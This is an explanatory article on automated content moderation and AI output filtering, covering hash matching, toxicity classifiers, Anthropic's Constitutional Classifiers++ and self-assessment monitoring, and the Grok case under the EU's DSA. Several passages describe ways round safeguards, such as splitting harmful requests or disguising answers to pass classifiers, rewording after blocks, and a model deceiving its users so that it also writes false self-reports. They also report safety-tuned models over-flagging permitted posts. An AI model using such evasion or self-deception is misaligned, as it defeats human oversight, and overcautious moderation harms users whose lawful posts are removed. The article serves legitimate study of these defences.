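# Automated Content Moderation: How Systems Are Built, Where They Err and How They Are Audited

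## What is automated content moderation, and how does it relate to AI safety?

Content moderation means finding content that breaks a law or a service's rules and acting on it. Any service that lets people post to one another does some moderation, from small forums to Facebook and YouTube. In automated content moderation, software finds some of this content and often acts on it too. A service may delete a post, show it to fewer people, put a warning label on it or suspend the account behind it.

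The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union law on how online services handle illegal content, explain their decisions and manage risks. Article 3 defines content moderation as activities, "whether automated or not", by which a provider detects, identifies and addresses illegal content or information that its terms and conditions forbid (Council of the European Union, 2022). Content is illegal if it breaks EU law or a member state's law that complies with EU law. The terms and conditions are a contract that the service writes, so it can legitimately act against a lawful post that breaks them. The definition also covers demotion, loss of advertising income and account suspension, and it applies only to information that the service's users provide.

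*Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) uses a narrower definition, which covers only systems that classify users' content by matching or prediction and then act on the result. This excludes recommendation systems and design choices, which also affect what people see. Matching checks whether new content is the same as a known example, such as a particular image. People first collect forbidden files, and the software then computes a short code, or hash, for each new upload and compares it with the hashes of those files. Prediction is used to judge content that nobody has seen before, for example whether a new post is hate speech. It uses a classifier, a program that assigns content to a category or scores how likely it is to belong there, usually after training on examples that people have labelled.

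Matching helped Facebook limit the spread of a video of the March 2019 attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. The gunman streamed the attack live on Facebook, and in the following 24 hours users tried to upload versions of the video at least 1.5 million times. Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of those uploads before anyone could watch them. Within hours of the attack, it had also added the hashes of about 800 edited versions to a database it shared with other companies. Matching depended on people having already identified the video, so it could not have stopped the original stream.

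### One post, from rule to appeal

Suppose a user posts a photograph of an armed man under the flag of a terrorist group, with a caption condemning the group's latest attack. Another user sees the flag and reports the post.

Moderation begins with a written rule. Gorwa and colleagues note that Facebook has traditionally allowed terrorist imagery when a reputable news organisation uses it or when the person posting it expresses condemnation. Under a rule like that, the same photograph can be allowed or prohibited depending on who posts it and what they say about it.

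The next step is detection. Here the platform learned of the post from a report, but software might have flagged it first by matching it to a known propaganda image or giving it a high classifier score. In the EU, a report can also carry legal weight, since a host that learns of illegal content and fails to act expeditiously can lose its protection from liability.

Then a person or a program has to decide whether the post breaks the rule. In 2018, Facebook described how it did this for posts supporting ISIS and al-Qaeda. A classifier scored each post, and specialist reviewers saw the highest-scoring posts first. The system removed a post without review only when its score was very high. The photograph in this example could score high for the wrong reason, because software can recognise a flag and a rifle more easily than disapproval.

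What happens next depends on the platform and on whom it wants to satisfy. YouTube's Content ID, which matches uploads against copyrighted material, lets the copyright holder choose between taking a video down and collecting a share of its advertising revenue. Twitter's Quality Filter left low-quality posts up but made them less visible, for instance by muting notifications. Suppose the platform decides to remove the photograph.

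The user can then appeal to a human reviewer, who will restore the post if they read the caption. Platforms have been slower to automate this step than the others. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced a broad move to AI enforcement in March but said that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts and in reports to law enforcement.

Engineers tend to draw the process as a loop. For example, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) puts the labelling of training examples before detection and an audit after the appeal, with the audit's findings feeding back into the system.

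### After training and filtering

Most AI safety work concerns a model and its outputs. Training shapes what a model tends to say, and an output filter, which checks the model's reply before or while the user sees it, catches some of what training missed. Moderation is the next stage. It deals with what happens after a person has pasted the reply or the generated image into a post and it circulates among people who never used the model. The platform usually has no control over the model that produced the material and has to work from the post itself. It may also have many such posts to handle because, as Kath and colleagues point out, language models have made it easy to produce abuse that is varied and tailored to its target.

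Platforms also use language models to moderate content. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhang of how these models label abusive text. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which were tuned to follow instructions, labelled too few posts as abusive. LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which were also tuned on human feedback, labelled too many, and Zhang attributed this to safety tuning that rewards caution. These models are old and current ones may lean differently, but caution trained into a chatbot can lead to the removal of permitted posts when a platform uses the model as a moderator.

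Automated moderation is a much older practice than AI safety. In 1993 an experimental spam filter called Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation was accidentally released on USENET, an early network of discussion boards. Wikipedia's volunteers later ran bots to counter vandalism. The usual tool for text was a list of banned words, but users soon learned to evade it by changing their spelling, and it also caught innocent words that contained rude ones. In 1997 the researcher Ellen Spertus tried to do better with hand-written linguistic clues, such as commands ("get lost!") and phrases like "you jerk". She also counted polite words in a message's favour.

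Statistical classifiers came next. *Aetheria* (2025), a paper proposing a newer system, lists Naive Bayes and support vector machines as the standard types. These learned from short runs of words but could not reliably tell a threat from talk about a video game, and deliberate misspellings got past them. The neural classifiers that followed, many of them built on Google's language model BERT, handled wording better but needed thousands of hand-labelled examples. According to Kath and colleagues, they still missed sarcasm and coded insults.

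Large platforms came to depend on automated moderation fairly late. In 2017, Facebook called its use of AI against extremist content "fairly recent", according to a July 2026 history of the practice by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In 2020, the pandemic reduced the number of human reviewers just as people were spending more time online, and companies filled the gap with software. EFF asked at the time that the change be temporary, but it now describes automation as a permanent feature of the business.

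A platform can give a large language model its written policy together with a post and ask whether the post breaks the policy, whereas older classifiers learned only from past verdicts. Meta said in February 2024 that it had begun testing models trained on its rules, according to Wisniak's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company would soon rely less on contractors. By June, language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests, and human review of some kinds of content might fall by more than 90 percent, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) makes a stronger claim, since it applies the 90 percent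 to staff. Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reported in November that TikTok is making a similar move.

### Four outcomes and three measures

Judging whether software does this job better than people partly involves counting right and wrong decisions. Each decision has four possible outcomes, because the post either breaks the rule or does not, and the system either acts on it or leaves it alone. The table shows invented figures for 1,000 posts, of which 50 break the rule.

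| | Post breaks the rule | Rule allows the post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System acts | 40 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) | 60 |
| System leaves it up | 10 (false negatives) | 930 (true negatives) | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 20 false positives are over-blocking, or action against content that the rule allows. The 10 false negatives are under-blocking, content that the rule forbids and the system left up. Three measures summarise the table:

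- Precision is the share of items acted on that really broke the rule: 40 / 60, or 67 percent.
- Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system acted on: 40 / 50, or 80 percent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of permitted items that the system wrongly acted on: 20 / 950, or about 2 percent.

The same 20 mistakes lower precision much more than they raise the false-positive rate, because they are a third of the system's removals but only 2 percent of the permitted posts. A critic could accurately cite the first share and the system's owner the second, so a published error figure means little unless readers know what it is a share of. In the second part of its series, EFF cites leaked Meta documents according to which the company's terrorism detection wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content "77 percent of the time". If that were the false-positive rate, Meta would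 have been deleting most of the ordinary Arabic posts it checked, which is hard to believe. More likely, 77 percent of the deletions were mistakes, which is still a terrible precision of 23 percent.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is less useful than it sounds. The system in the table is 97 percent accurate, but a system that never acted would be 95 percent accurate. Wisniak also reports a researcher's argument that a single accuracy figure combines easy and hard cases, which hides how well a system handles the cases people disagree about.

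Some well-known figures measure something else. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. This figure measures how often AI found the removed posts first. It doesn't measure how many posts Facebook missed or how many it removed wrongly.

### Errors to reduce, or speech to govern

To fill in the table, someone must first decide which of the 1,000 posts break the rule. People who work on moderation disagree about how much of the problem lies in those decisions.

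On one view, moderation means applying given rules with fewer mistakes, and companies usually present their work this way. Meta said in March 2026 that in early tests its newer AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while cutting the rate of mistakes by more than 60 percent, and that its rules were not changing. In November it gave broader figures, saying that the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations (The Guardian, quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta employees told The Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that they should leave up. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages from its own tests, and an average over all enforcement can improve while the difficult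 cases get worse.

Gorwa and colleagues argue for the other view, that moderation is a way of governing speech and that people disagree about what the right answer is. Even a perfectly accurate detector of toxic speech, they say, would have to favour one definition of offence over others, and so would burden some groups more than others. They also point out that although Facebook said it found 99.6 percent of terrorist propaganda proactively, somebody had to decide which organisations counted as terrorist, and the company reported takedown numbers only for ISIS and al-Qaeda. Their larger worry is that if moderation runs smoothly, people will stop asking who makes these decisions, just as hardly anyone still thinks about who decides what counts as spam.

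Evidence suggests that the labels are unreliable. Kath and colleagues summarise 2022 work by Hartvigsen in which annotators agreed only moderately on whether subtly toxic statements were harmful. A 2024 study by Yao found that annotators prone to harsh self-judgement marked significantly more messages as harmful than others did. A classifier trained on such labels learns the judgement of a particular annotator or a majority, and any precision figure computed from the labels depends on whose judgement was used.

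How much this matters depends on the content. Almost nobody contests the answer for a known image of child abuse, so the engineering view covers nearly everything important. Copyright is harder, because a system can match a song correctly and still be wrong about infringement if the video is a legal parody. Arguments about hate speech are mostly about how to define it.

The governance view can be overstated, though, because some of the failures its supporters cite are also ordinary errors. YouTube's systems removed thousands of videos that activists had uploaded to document atrocities in the Syrian war, and software better at telling documentation from propaganda would have left many of them up. But Facebook once had a rule that treated all racial categories alike on paper and gave no protection from hate speech to sub-categories such as "black children". Better software would not have helped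 there, because even a system with perfect precision and recall would have enforced the rule.

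## How does moderating what people post differ from filtering what a model says?

A platform moderates what its users write to one another. An AI service is also responsible for what its own model writes, and it can check a reply while the model is still producing it. Both use written rules, classifiers and hash databases, and both suspend accounts, but they differ in when they check text and what they know about it.

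### One conversation, from request to review

A student might ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for help with a chemistry problem and attach a photo of the worksheet.

The service checks the request first. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes two such checks. Software compares uploaded images with hashes of known child abuse imagery, and several classifiers score the conversation, each for one kind of harm. The classifiers are Claude models that Anthropic prompted or specially trained for this task.

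Anthropic can respond to a suspicious request without refusing it by adding instructions to the system prompt, the background text that the model reads along with the user's message. These instructions can steer the reply away from spam or malware, for example. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops Claude from answering at all.

Then the service checks the reply. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and users usually see them as they appear. The filter therefore scores the reply repeatedly as it grows and cuts it off if the score crosses a threshold. This is harder than classifying a finished post, because a harmful reply can begin with several harmless sentences.

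If the filter flags the exchange, the service can refuse or fall back to a less capable model. Claude Fable 5 uses a fallback for flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology. Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers these requests and the service notifies the user. It also reports that Fable 5 at first had a hidden safeguard against suspected competitors. Fallback makes a false positive less harmful, because a student with a harmless question still gets an answer, probably a good one, while an attacker gets weaker help. It also tempts a company to flag more requests, since each mistake does less damage.

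Some misuse only becomes visible later, across many conversations. For example, someone running a network of fake accounts may ask for one innocuous comment at a time. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a way to find such patterns, in which a model summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. Anthropic can then warn the account's owner or close the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users.

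Reviewing requests later requires a record of them, and some business customers don't let Anthropic keep one. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, November 2026) reports on a public beta for these customers that flags misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

These safeguards protect only the traffic that passes through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that a better classifier would not have prevented.

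### Constitutional Classifiers++

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail a filter they built at Anthropic to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its job is much narrower than that of a platform's moderation system, which also has to deal with harassment, fraud and hate speech.

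The "constitution" is a written list of what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of allowing college chemistry homework but forbidding the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A language model turns the list into training data by writing examples of allowed and forbidden conversations. Each conversation is labeled according to the rule it was written to illustrate, so nobody has to classify real chats by hand. Anthropic then trains a classifier on these conversations and can generate a new set if the rules change.

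The drawback is that the classifier learns the generating model's version of the rule, from conversations that may not resemble real ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest training on data closer to real traffic and on examples near the boundary between allowed and forbidden content, where the classifier is most likely to block a chemistry student's question by mistake.

In the previous generation of the system, one classifier checked the request and another checked the reply. Testers got past them by scattering pieces of a harmful request through harmless-looking material, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it seemed harmless on its own. Anthropic therefore replaced both with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the request that prompted it. This worked better but needed 50 percent more computation.

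To reduce computation, the team ran a lighter check first and used the heavier one only on the exchanges it flagged. The first check can flag too many exchanges because a flagged exchange is only checked again.

In the final system, the first check is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token it computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

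score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations from every layer of the model, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of harm. The model has already computed the activations to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

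Training the probe raises a problem that a moderator of finished posts doesn't have. The label applies to the whole conversation, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50 percent throughout that opening, since one of the two conversations is labelled "harmful".

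Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the error at each token in proportion to e^(score/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens with low scores count for very little, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with little penalty. A high score in a harmless conversation counts heavily. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average in deployment, so one odd word can't trigger the alarm.

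When the averaged score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with a separate classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On a set of attack attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe was also more likely to flag benign scientific questions, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anything by itself. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a two-stage design, but that its first stage only identifies the topic, for example whether a conversation concerns biology.

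The table gives results for four designs. "Attempts" are queries from testers whom Anthropic paid to break the system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
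|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the last design adds roughly 1 percent to the computation needed to run the chatbot itself, for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The first published version added 23.7 percent.

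The refusal figure comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on December 1, 2025. The system ran in shadow mode, scoring real conversations without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99 percent of it. The system would have refused 0.05 percent of all traffic, or one query in 2,000.

Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, including any that deserved it. It is therefore best read as an upper limit on wrongful refusals. These won't have been spread evenly across users, since the filter may block a toxicologist every week and will probably never block someone planning a holiday.

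Anthropic also advertises an 87 percent drop in refusals, measured against the 0.38 percent refusal rate of its first published version. Compared with the previous generation in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and the two designs in between refused less often than the final one. The last step did clearly make the system much less expensive to run.

Attack testing found too few vulnerabilities to show whether the final system is more secure than the two-classifier cascade. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the rate they found them in the cascade, they would have found about two. No attack got the final system to answer all eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. No attack from the bounty programme had fully defeated the cascade either, but experts outside the programme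 used automated tools and a lot of effort to find attacks that worked broadly against it.

### A model that reviews its own conversations

Constitutional Classifiers++ is built to stop a small class of very dangerous replies. For the wider range of misuse, Anthropic introduced another method in October 2026, which *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes. After each reply, the system appends a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm it was, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, and adds a sentence of explanation.

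The user never sees this exchange, and it doesn't become part of the conversation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese press account of the method. Like the probe, it takes little extra computing because the system already holds its computations for the conversation in memory. It only has to process the extra instruction and a few tokens of output, which 凤凰网 says adds under 2 percent.

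Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1 percent.

These percentages measure agreement with another model. If both models overlook some form of misuse, it doesn't count as a miss. If self-assessment correctly flags a conversation that the stronger classifier passed, that counts as a false positive. The two models' judgments are also not independent. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trained Claude to write its assessments from examples by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarded it for giving similar priority scores. High agreement therefore partly shows that Claude learned to copy the stronger model's judgments, including any mistakes. To learn how much misuse gets past both, Anthropic would need people to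 review a random sample of the conversations that neither model flagged.

Even with a perfect reference, individual flags would be unreliable. If 1,000 out of a million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would flag 780 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so 93 percent of the flags would be wrong. That error rate is tolerable when someone will sort and investigate the flagged conversations, but it is much too high to justify refusing people on the basis of a flag.

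Every night, 凤凰网 reports, Anthropic's system groups flags by organisation and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to the safety team. In tests, live blocking only lowered attackers' success rate from 79 to 54 percent. Blocking shows attackers which message set off the filter, so they can try another wording. A silent flag doesn't reveal this, but it also leaves innocent users unaware that they have been flagged.

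Stronger evidence for self-assessment comes from the misuse it has found. 凤凰网 says it uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children. Zhang and colleagues say that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. These cases show that self-assessment adds something to the other layers, but not how much all the layers miss together.

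An obvious objection to asking a model to report on a conversation is that the conversation may have just fooled it. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small external classifier, despite its weaknesses, is separate from whatever prompt fooled the main model. Self-assessment assumes that a new instruction is enough to undo that prompt's effect. It probably often is, since the model is now asked what happened in the conversation rather than how to respond. The method would be much weaker against a model that was itself deceiving its users, because the same model could also write a false report.

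A more capable model, however, can catch more violations. In 凤凰网's account, the smallest of four models caught about 16 percent of violations and the largest caught 96 percent at the same false-positive rate. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a forum post, argues that spotting misuse is a capability like any other and improves with the model. It also complains that outsiders have no access to the leading companies' monitoring systems, a limitation that applies to nearly every figure in this part of the subject. O'Shei advises keeping both kinds of check, as Anthropic does.

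### Where filtering and moderation part ways

When Facebook deletes a post, it removes something that one person said to others, whereas Anthropic is deciding what its own product will say when Claude declines to explain a chemical synthesis. Each case of over-blocking by a model's filter is therefore usually less serious, since the user can rephrase the question or try another chatbot. It is also harder to notice, because only the person who asked misses the answer, while a deleted post had an author and perhaps some readers who can complain in public.

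One person reads a chatbot's reply, while a post can reach millions. Platforms can set priorities by audience size, because a rule-breaking post with ten views is usually a small matter. Audience size is a poor guide for weapons instructions, since a single reader may be enough to cause harm. This helps explain why AI companies pay to check each exchange before it finishes, while platforms do much of their work after publication. Platforms can restore a post they removed by mistake, but an AI company can't recall an answer that somebody has read.

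The difference in timing has exceptions. Hash matching stopped most copies of the Christchurch video before anyone could watch them, and self-assessment resembles moderation more than filtering because it is slow, ranks cases for people to review and targets accounts.

Neither kind of check has the full context. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for fifty angry reviews of a restaurant. The filter has the request but not its purpose, which could be a class on detecting fraud or a campaign against a competitor. The review site can detect fifty new accounts attacking one restaurant in an afternoon, but it doesn't have the prompt. An AI company can ask users for some of the missing context. In Anthropic's self-assessment, according to 凤凰网, an administrator can declare that a team is authorised to test particular software, and Claude then stops flagging work on those targets.

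The law has developed mostly around posts. The DSA requires platforms to let people report illegal content and to handle complaints about their decisions, and *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* announces that Meta has promised to make both easier on Facebook and Instagram. These remedies depend on somebody other than the author seeing the content and on the author wanting it back. A private chat with a model has no outside reader, and the author of the reply is software. A user who is wrongly refused can still complain to the company, but the DSA's definition of moderation covers information that users provide, and a model's reply doesn't obviously fit that definition.

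Two other kinds of rule reach AI models more directly. One bans certain tools outright. For example, an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which undress people in photographs, took effect in the first week of December 2026. The other requires very large services to assess and reduce the risks they create, whether a person or an AI model wrote the content.

### Grok, where the two met

Moderating posts and filtering a model's output are hardest to keep separate when a platform builds a model into its own service. X, formerly Twitter, has done this since 2024 with Grok, an AI tool that lets users generate text and images and adds context to their posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026).

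In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok alter photographs of real people. It produced images that showed people, including children, undressed and in sexualised poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse were created and spread on X, and links to research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

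Grok's filter on requests failed first. A filter can identify a request to undress the person in a photograph before any image exists and without information about who will see it. An adult might in theory have consented, which no filter could verify, but a rule against undressing any real person would block very few legitimate requests. Consent is irrelevant when the person is a child. A second check, on the finished image, could have caught what the first missed. Vergnolle cites claims that Grok lacked "industry-standard guardrails" and internal documents suggesting that its safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. She concludes that the guardrails "were removed, or never built".

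Moderation should have been the second safeguard. Matching would have helped little at first because the pictures were new, so X would have needed image classifiers, user reports and quick reviewers. X could also know which images came from Grok, an advantage platforms rarely have with AI-generated material, and it could have held those images back for checking. Its own risk reports gave it little reason to do so. In one, X called child abuse imagery a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on the platform a "low risk item". X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual reports it had produced under the DSA.

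X also let Grok publish images directly on the platform, a product decision that is neither moderation nor filtering. An ordinary image generator gives a picture to one user, who must then choose to publish it, and Grok removed that step. The filter's failure is still mostly to blame for the images' existence. A working filter would have left few of them for moderators to catch, while even good moderation would have let them circulate until somebody caught them.

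EU regulators don't have to divide the blame in this way. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on January 26 into whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok's functions on its platform in the EU. Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that the legal basis is Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. Those articles concern the risks of a service as a whole, so a missing filter, weak moderation and a reckless product design can all count against X. Much depends on whether Grok is part of X's service. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concludes that Grok is either part of the service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case.

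The Commission had not decided the case by December 3, 2026, when Vergnolle's article appeared. In a DSA case, the Commission usually issues preliminary findings, the company can reply, and the Commission may then issue a decision and a fine. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), also published on December 3, in a case about scam advertisements.

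The Grok case is separate from X's earlier dispute under the DSA, in which the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. The US government is backing Elon Musk's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The compliance plan that the Commission approved in July is also part of that earlier dispute (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026).

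Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban on nudification tools when it had yet to enforce its existing rules. She is probably right about Grok, since the risk duties already applied to X. But a small nudification app that publishes nothing has no platform to moderate and is far too small for the DSA's strictest duties. Its images can only be stopped inside the tool, and a rule about the tool is the more direct way to require that.

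## How does software recognise content that breaks a rule?

Moderation software recognises forbidden content by matching it against known examples, running trained classifiers, or prompting language models with the written rule. Large platforms use all three methods, often one after another.

### Matching known files

An ordinary file hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it can't match a banned picture that someone has cropped or recompressed. A perceptual hash is a short code that software computes from what the picture looks like, so a slightly altered copy gets a similar code.

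One of the simplest versions shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares, then writes a 1 for each square brighter than the grid's average and a 0 for each of the others. The table shows this for a grid of 16 squares, with brightness measured from 0 (black) to 255 (white). In the edited copy, someone has brightened the whole picture by 20 and added a dark logo in the bottom right corner.

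| Row of the grid | Original | Code | Edited copy | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200, 190, 60, 50 | 1100 | 220, 210, 80, 70 | 1100 |
| 2 | 210, 180, 70, 40 | 1100 | 230, 200, 90, 60 | 1100 |
| 3 | 90, 80, 150, 160 | 0011 | 110, 100, 170, 180 | 0011 |
| 4 | 60, 50, 170, 120 | 0011 | 80, 70, 190, 30 | 0010 |

Brightening alone would not change the code, because it raises the average by the same amount as each brightness value. The logo flips one bit, so the two codes differ in 1 of 16 positions. The software counts these differences, and the total is called the Hamming distance. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about eight positions. A service that treats a distance of 2 or less as a match would catch this copy.

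Sixteen bits are too few for real use. Of the 65,536 possible codes, 137 lie within a distance of 2 of any given code, so if pictures were spread evenly over the codes, about one unrelated picture in 480 would match by accident. Real systems use longer codes, such as the 256-bit codes produced by PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019.

Some simple edits still defeat the method. Mirroring the original picture in the table changes all 16 bits. A platform can prepare for this by also storing codes for altered versions, as Facebook did with the Christchurch video.

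Companies can also share hashes through a database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017, at first to address material related to ISIS, and widened its scope after the Christchurch attack. Other members have included Discord, Dropbox, Airbnb and Zoom. A member that finds a terrorist image or video can submit its hash, and other members can check their uploads against it. Members exchange only hashes, so they can block a video without circulating it.

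Sharing hashes also spreads mistakes. A company can't reconstruct a picture from its hash, so it has to trust the member that submitted it. One bad entry can block a lawful image on several services. In 2020 the legal scholar Evelyn Douek called the forum a "content cartel", and human rights groups questioned it about the removal of evidence of war crimes. Each member decides whether to act on a match, but a small company with no terrorism specialists has little basis for overruling one.

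A correct match shows only that two files look alike. The hash is computed from the picture and not the caption, so the terrorist-flag photograph from the first section would get the same hash whoever posted it. Matching works best where context hardly matters, as with known images of child abuse. It also misses new photographs, because they aren't in any database yet.

### Learning from labelled examples

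Software uses a classifier to recognise new content that breaks a rule. To build one, a company collects thousands of posts, pays people to label them and adjusts the program's internal weights until its scores come close to the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the policy. It has to infer the rule from what the forbidden examples have in common.

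The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It takes a comment and returns a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity". Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The API also scores threats, insults and other attributes separately. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, including some from the comment systems of the New York Times and Vox Media.

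Since raters often disagree, one label per comment isn't enough. For a dataset that Jigsaw released to other developers, between 3 and 10 people usually rated each comment, as VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* describes, and the aim was to predict the probability that a person would find it toxic. Suppose seven of ten raters call a comment toxic. If the classifier's score is p, a standard measure of its error is

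error = −0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

If the training label records that seven of ten raters objected to an item, the error is smallest when the classifier's score, p, is 0.7, so training pushes the score towards the share of raters who objected. Many datasets keep only the majority's verdict. The error then becomes −ln(p), which keeps falling until p = 1, so the classifier learns to treat a 7–3 split like a unanimous vote.

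Keeping the split preserves the disagreement, but how much raters disagree still depends on who they are. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that, with other factors held constant statistically, the odds of a "toxic" rating were 1.64 times as high if the rater identified as LGBTQ+. For a comment that would otherwise split raters evenly, that raises the chance of a "toxic" rating from 50 to 62 percent. The odds were 0.78 times as high among people who regularly saw others being targeted, possibly because they had become desensitised. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) also found that raters' identities affected their labels on comments about identity. A company therefore makes a policy decision when it recruits raters.

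Under Perspective's published definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues report that the labelling instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic for either reason, so the classifier learned a broader rule than the published one. The service also scored each text by itself, without information about who was speaking to whom, and ignored everything after the first 501 characters.

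The score is also easy to misread, because its meaning depends on how common toxic comments are. Jigsaw scaled it against a set of comments that was half toxic. Suppose nine in ten comments scoring about 0.9 in that set were toxic, which is odds of 9 to 1. On a forum where only 2 percent of comments are toxic, the odds for the same score fall to 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18 to 1, so only about 16 percent of comments with that score would be toxic. A moderator who took 0.9 to mean "90 percent certain" would delete many harmless comments.

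A classifier can also learn the wrong pattern from accurate labels. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces this kind of error to the training set, where most comments containing identity terms were toxic. People had labelled those comments correctly, but the classifier learned to associate the identity terms themselves with toxicity.

Classifiers need retraining as language changes, and Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test set, with a later version, about 10,000 texts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a safety benchmark. AI developers had used Perspective both to remove toxic text from training data and to grade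 the finished models, so a mistake in it could pass through both stages unnoticed.

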